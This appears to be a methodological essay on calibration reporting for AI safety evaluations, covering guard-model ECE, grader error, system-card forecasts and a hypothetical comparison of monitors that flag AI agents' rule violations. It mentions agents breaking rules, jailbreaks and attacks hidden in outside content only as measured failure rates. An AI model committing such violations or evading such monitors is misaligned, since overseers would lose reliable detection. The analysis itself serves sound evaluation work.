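The most familiar case is a model's confidence in its own answers. On the leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues say that accuracy below 10% with calibration errors above 80% is strong evidence of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* disputes this because calibration error only measures how well a model estimates its accuracy after answering. It argues that in many applications a model should withhold a doubtful answer instead of giving it with a low confidence score, which some users will ignore.

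Operators of harm classifiers need probabilities that let them choose a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a classifier that gives only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. The label-only classifier had an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. The reasoning classifier put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, so its operator had almost no thresholds to choose from. With at most 1% of harmless requests blocked, the reasoning classifier kept about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful items it catches).

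The same issue arises with automated graders. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains models to estimate whether a harm classifier's decision is correct, so that people can check the doubtful ones. On datasets held out from training, these estimators ranked decisions well, but the best ECE was 0.206. People can therefore use the estimates to choose which decisions to check first, but not to tell how many errors remain among the unchecked ones.

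A grader's mistakes also distort the measured violation rate. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of its sessions, and a grader catches 80% of these violations but wrongly flags 3% of the other sessions. The measured rate is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.5%, more than twice the true rate. An evaluator who has measured both error rates on sessions labelled by people can calculate the true rate from the measured one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on correcting for an imperfect AI judge when certifying that a failure rate is below some limit.

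Developers also forecast how a model will behave after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's staff. On matched tasks, the new model received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than its predecessor did. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside users have different tasks. To learn whether such forecasts are calibrated, a developer would have to publish many of them and later compare each one with the observed rate.

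### What current reports disclose

The calibration error published with Humanity's Last Exam is probably the best known for language models. For content-safety classifiers, often called guard models, the most detailed study is by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets. The two sources disclose different things:

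| | Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 2,500 | 100 to 2,853 in each main dataset |
| Bins | "Default" settings of published code | 15 of equal width |
| Accuracy | Yes | F1 score instead |
| Base rate | Same as accuracy | 13% to 100% unsafe |
| Item mixture | Questions that earlier models failed, by subject | Each dataset separately, then a plain average |
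| Uncertainty | For accuracy only | None for ECE |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the guard flags.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

Two models near the top of the leaderboard have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, with 95% intervals of about two points either way. Their calibration errors are 20 and 51, reported without intervals. With 2,500 questions, a difference that large can't be due to chance, but readers can't tell whether a difference of two or three points is.

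Mean confidence is also missing, although it would help explain the errors. A model that states 100% confidence on every question has a calibration error equal to its error rate. The top model, with 54.8% accuracy, would therefore score 45 if it were always certain, and its actual error is 39. The model in 20th place, with 20.3% accuracy, would score 80, and its actual error is 34. The two published errors are similar, but only the top model's is close to what constant certainty would produce.

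The bin settings are also uncertain. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the metric as using 20 equal-width bins. *TCSAlgBench* ran the released code on 398 problems with a bin setting of 40. *AssertBench* (2025), which prints its code for the same kind of error, sorts answers by confidence and puts 50 in each bin. To compare these scores, readers have to find out which settings each team actually used.

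The same testing procedure gives very different results on easy questions. Scale AI, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam, also used the procedure on GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems. OpenAI's o3-mini stated an average confidence of 100% and got 96.2% right, for a calibration error of 4. Phan and colleagues report an error of 80 for the same model on the exam. Another OpenAI model, o3, was underconfident on GSM8K, with 84% average confidence, 96.7% accuracy and an error of 24. o3-mini may have the lower error on GSM8K only because it states high confidence on every question, so GSM8K alone is not enough to show that it is better calibrated than o3 in general.

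#### Guard models

Liu and colleagues found that guard models are generally overconfident. They ranked the models by a plain average of ECE over datasets, so a dataset of 100 prompts counts as much as one of 2,853. With their table of results and dataset sizes, one can instead weight each dataset by its number of prompts. ToxicChat, in the last column, contains prompts from real users of a demonstration chatbot, and 12.7% of the prompts are unsafe.

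| Guard model | Plain average ECE | Weighted by prompts | ToxicChat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 22.0% | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 22.7% | 20.6% | 20.5% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9% | 19.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama-Guard | 28.5% | 18.3% | 11.0% |

WildGuard goes from best to worst of the six guards. Two of the seven datasets contain only unsafe prompts, and WildGuard's ECEs on them are just 4.4% and 6.3%. These two datasets hold 5% of all the prompts but get 29% of the weight in the plain average. A guard that called everything unsafe with 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0 on both. One recalibration method moved WildGuard in that direction, lowering its ECE to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two datasets but raising it from 33.8% to 58.7% on a mostly safe dataset.

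Neither average describes a real use. ToxicChat probably comes closest, and WildGuard does poorly there.

Liu and colleagues recalibrated the guards by fitting temperature scaling on one dataset, XSTest, but then included XSTest in the average ECE. For Llama-Guard, that average fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, and XSTest accounts for nearly three-quarters of the improvement. They also compared guards on responses from ten language models, with only 33 to 69 responses from each. On 33 responses, a perfectly calibrated guard could have an expected ECE as high as about 15% if its confidences were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so much of the variation between the ten groups may be noise.

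Another result shows why mean confidence matters. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Whatever the base rate, an F1 score that high means it got at most 13.4% of the prompts wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers, so at least 21 of the 34.9 points must come from underconfidence, unless one of the figures is mistaken. Liu and colleagues present the result as a concern about reliability without saying whether WildGuard was overconfident or underconfident.

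*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) adds a useful measure for guard models, the share of all items that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Its model, LLaDA-Guard, did well on this measure and had the lowest average ECE, 0.0875. But a perfectly calibrated guard that reports 95% confidence on every item would get 5% of items wrong with high confidence, while one that never reports more than 90% would score 0. The measure is easier to interpret beside the rate expected under perfect calibration, which is the sum of 1 − confidence over the items above 90%, divided by the number of all items.

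#### System cards

The GPT-6 Astra card is unusually clear about what its safety tests don't represent. OpenAI built several of them around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are not those of average production traffic. It also gives 95% intervals for its tests against a fixed set of jailbreaks, and notes that older models do worse on these tests because the attacks were designed to defeat those models. These warnings should keep readers from mistaking the test error rates for rates in ordinary use. To estimate the ordinary rates, a reader would need results for each kind of request and its share of traffic.

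### A reporting standard

These failures suggest eight things that a calibration report should contain:

1. A target mixture: the kinds of item the system will face and the expected share of each. Without one, readers may assume that an error of 80 on questions chosen for their difficulty, or of 4 on easy maths, applies to everyday use.
2. Bins and slices fixed in advance, where a slice is a group of items reported separately. This stops an evaluator from choosing the version with the best result. The plan should also name the data for any recalibration and keep it out of the test.
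3. The number of items, the accuracy or base rate, and the mean confidence. These show whether a small ECE could be noise and whether the system is overconfident or underconfident overall.
4. A reliability diagram with the number of items at each point, or the same information as a table. This exposes a system that puts nearly all its scores at 0 and 1, as the reasoning classifier did.
5. A proper score beside that of a simple baseline. The baseline should state each slice's base rate, since a single pooled rate would reward a system merely for knowing which slice an item is in. This prevents an uninformative system from winning on ECE.
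6. Results for each slice, so that overconfidence in one can't cancel underconfidence in another.
7. The headline results under other reasonable bins and mixtures. If a ranking changes, as it did for WildGuard, readers should know.
8. Paired differences between systems, with intervals that allow for related items. Without them, a reader may take a lucky lead for a real one.

The last requirement matters because test items often come in families, such as several questions about one passage or several attempts at one task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is the usual reference for handling this in language-model tests. *evalci* (2026), a software library, computes intervals by resampling whole families instead of single items. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a 2026 study by Messing found that standard errors from typical language-model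 evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so intervals computed from them would be about half as wide as they should be.

### Reweighting to a target mixture

A test set doesn't need to have the same mixture as the target, as long as it contains enough items of each kind. Suppose slice g should make up a share w_g of the target, and the average Brier score or log loss on its n_g test items is S_g. The score for the target mixture is

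S = Σ_g w_g S_g

If s_g is the standard deviation of the item scores within slice g, the standard error is

SE = √( Σ_g w_g² s_g² / n_g )

The same formulas work for comparing two systems if S_g is the average difference between their scores on the same items and s_g is the standard deviation of those differences. When items are related, the evaluator replaces s_g²/n_g with a variance computed from whole families of related items.

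The standard error also shows where more data would help. For a fixed number of items, it is smallest when each n_g is proportional to w_g s_g. A slice therefore needs more items if it is common in use or if its scores vary a lot.

The ECE doesn't average in this way. The evaluator has to give each item in slice g a weight of w_g/n_g and recompute every bin:

ECE = Σ_b | Σ_g (w_g/n_g) Σ_(i in g and b) (f_i − y_i) |

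Here f_i is the stated probability and y_i is the outcome. Gaps in different slices can still cancel within a bin, so a weighted average of the slices' ECEs can be much higher than the recomputed ECE. Both numbers are useful, but only the recomputed one is the ECE for the target.

Like weighting by class, reweighting assumes that the items in each slice resemble those in deployment. A harm classifier calibrated for a different base rate may first need the correction for prior shift.

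### A worked report

A hypothetical company uses a monitor that reads each of an AI agent's work sessions and estimates the probability that the agent broke a rule. Staff review every session with an estimate above 0.2. The company wants to replace this monitor and announces that the new one cuts the ECE from 0.079 to 0.009.

The full report starts with the plan. Before seeing any results, the company divided sessions into short and long ones and set a target mixture of 40% short and 60% long, with a range of 40% to 80% long. It chose the Brier score as the main measure and treated each stated probability as its own bin. The test has 2,000 sessions, four from each of 500 tasks. Only 500 sessions are long, because they take much longer to label. The labellers found violations in 376 sessions, a base rate of 0.188. The mean stated probability is 0.188 for the new monitor and 0.263 for the current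 one.

To keep the arithmetic short, both monitors divide the sessions of each length into the same lower-risk and higher-risk groups:

| Sessions | Number | Violations | Observed | New monitor | Current monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, lower risk | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Short, higher risk | 500 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Long, lower risk | 300 | 72 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
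| Long, higher risk | 200 | 104 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The new monitor ignores session length. It overstates the risk of short sessions by 0.05 and understates that of long ones by 0.14 to 0.17. With three short sessions for every long one, these errors almost cancel, so its ECE is about what a perfectly calibrated monitor would get by chance. The current monitor overstates the risk of short sessions by 0.10 but is nearly right on long ones. Neither monitor's ECE would change with five or ten equal-width bins, so checking only the binning would not have revealed a problem.

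| Measure | New monitor | Current monitor | Base rate of each slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, test mixture | 0.009 | 0.079 | |
| ECE, short sessions | 0.050 | 0.100 | |
| ECE, long sessions | 0.152 | 0.014 | |
| ECE, target mixture | 0.071 | 0.048 | |
| Brier score, test mixture | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.144 |
| Brier score, short sessions | 0.104 | 0.112 | 0.116 |
| Brier score, long sessions | 0.233 | 0.210 | 0.228 |
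| Brier score, target mixture | 0.181 | 0.170 | 0.183 |

On the test mixture, the two monitors have the same Brier score, so the company can't use the large difference in ECE to judge which is more useful. On the target mixture, the current monitor is better on both measures. The new monitor barely beats a forecast that uses the base rate for each session length, and on long sessions it does worse. Averaging the new monitor's ECEs across slices with the target weights would give 0.111 instead of 0.071, because errors still partly cancel in the target mixture.

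The paired differences show whether the current monitor's lead could be luck. The new monitor's Brier score is lower by 0.0075 on short sessions, with a standard error of 0.0008, and higher by 0.0231 on long ones, with a standard error of 0.0061. For the target mixture, the difference is

0.4 × (−0.0075) + 0.6 × 0.0231 = 0.0109

and its standard error is

√( 0.4² × 0.0008² + 0.6² × 0.0061² ) = 0.0037

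But sessions from the same task resemble one another. If their score differences have a correlation of 0.2, having four sessions per task multiplies the variance by 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the standard error becomes 0.0047. The 95% interval for the current monitor's lead is then 0.002 to 0.020. If the company had tested the monitors on separate, equally large sets of sessions, the standard error would have been at least 0.009, and the interval would have included zero.

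The new monitor has the better Brier score only if fewer than about 25% of sessions are long. At the bottom of the company's range, with 40% long sessions, the current monitor leads by 0.005, but the interval runs from −0.002 to 0.011. With 80% long sessions, it leads by 0.017, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.029. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 500 long sessions, so the company should label more of those.

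With a review threshold of 0.2, staff using the new monitor would skip the 300 lower-risk long sessions, 72 of which contain violations. Staff using the current monitor would review all 300. The full table therefore supports keeping the current monitor for now, although the announcement supports switching. Because session length is known when the monitor scores a session, the company could also recalibrate the new monitor separately for short and long sessions and test it again on new data.

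### What clinical reporting guidance offers

Medicine has had reporting rules for prediction models since 2015. The current version, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), covers regression and machine learning models that estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. Researchers, doctors, patients, regulators and others helped choose the checklist's 27 main items and 52 sub-items, and 200 people took part in the second of two survey rounds.

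Much of the standard above has a counterpart in TRIPOD+AI. Under that guideline, researchers should describe the target population and intended use, explain how representative the data are, and justify the sample size. They should report the number of outcome events as well as patients, which is important for rare harms. They should give confidence intervals for performance estimates, including for key subgroups, and report any differences in performance they examined between clusters such as hospitals. If they balanced the classes, they have to say why and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. The glossary recommends judging calibration from a smoothed curve of observed against estimated risk.

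Safety evaluators could adopt most of this unchanged. The requirement to say where readers can find the study protocol, or that there wasn't one, would be especially easy to copy. It lets readers see when a study had no plan, though it doesn't force anyone to plan ahead.

TRIPOD+AI leaves other choices open because it covers reporting and doesn't prescribe methods. Its checklist includes all performance measures and the reasons for choosing them, but doesn't require a proper score, paired differences or results for several mixtures. Those matter more for language models because developers compare them on public rankings and then release them to a changing population of users. Developers also usually know less about future prompts than a hospital knows about its future patients.

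A checklist also doesn't guarantee good reports. *In-hospital mortality risk prediction models for patients with acute coronary syndrome*, a review, found that every study it included lacked transparency about how researchers had built the model, even though the TRIPOD checklist already existed. Journals and regulators can refuse incomplete clinical studies, but nobody has a similar power over system cards unless a law or a customer requires it.

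### Objections to a longer report

#### More numbers give developers more to choose from

A company that publishes 30 numbers can quote the best one in its press release. Publishing a single ECE doesn't remove this risk, because the company can choose the bins, the datasets and the average beforehand. In the guard-model study, using a different average moved WildGuard from first place to last. A full table at least lets other people find the unfavourable results.

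The best protection is to name the headline measure, the slices and the target mixture before the test, and publish the plan with a date. A report can still include results outside the plan if it labels them as exploratory. When a report tests many differences for significance, it should correct for all of them. The *evalci* library does this for every pair of models, including pairs the user might leave out of the report. A dated plan is weak protection if the developer has already run the test in private, so an outside evaluator with unpublished items is better when the stakes are high.

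#### Nobody knows the target mixture before release

Developers don't know exactly what people will ask a new model, but they usually have traffic from earlier models. Where that traffic is a poor guide, they can give a range for a slice's share of the questions. The average of a proper score changes in a straight line as one slice's share grows, so all its values within the range lie between the values at the two ends. With fixed bins, the ECE is also highest at one of the ends, but it can be much lower in the middle, where errors cancel. An evaluator who reports only a central mixture could therefore unintentionally report the lowest ECE in the range.

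Attackers will look for the slice where a system is weakest, so the worst slice is a better guide to performance against them than any average. In the worked report, the worst slice is long sessions, where the new monitor's Brier score is 0.233. Attackers can also try repeatedly and invent attacks that no slice covers. OpenAI reports one set of results by number of attempts. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate for attacks hidden in outside content was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor. Reporting results this way is more informative than guessing what share of traffic will be hostile, though it still covers only known kinds of attack.

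#### People need one number to track progress

A regulator or safety team that tracks a system over several years can't compare 30 numbers at every release. They can reasonably use one number if it is a proper score on a fixed reference mixture of questions, reported beside the same baseline each time. ECE is a poor choice because it can improve when errors start to cancel or when a model becomes less informative.

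Keeping the mixture fixed takes some effort because test sets need updating over time. In September 2026, the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam replaced some easy questions with harder ones in HLE-Rolling, a continually updated copy of the exam. A model's calibration error could rise on the new version even if the model hadn't changed. OpenAI warns that most scores from its earlier system cards aren't comparable with its latest scores because the policies, graders and datasets have changed.

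Evaluators can link scores from two versions of a test by running the same models on both. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which corrects faulty questions in the exam, reports accuracy and calibration error for eight models before and after the corrections. A safety team could do the same whenever it replaces part of its test, and keep the old items in use for at least one more release. It should also update the target mixture as use changes, but publish the score under the new mixture separately so that a change in what users ask isn't mistaken for a change in the model.
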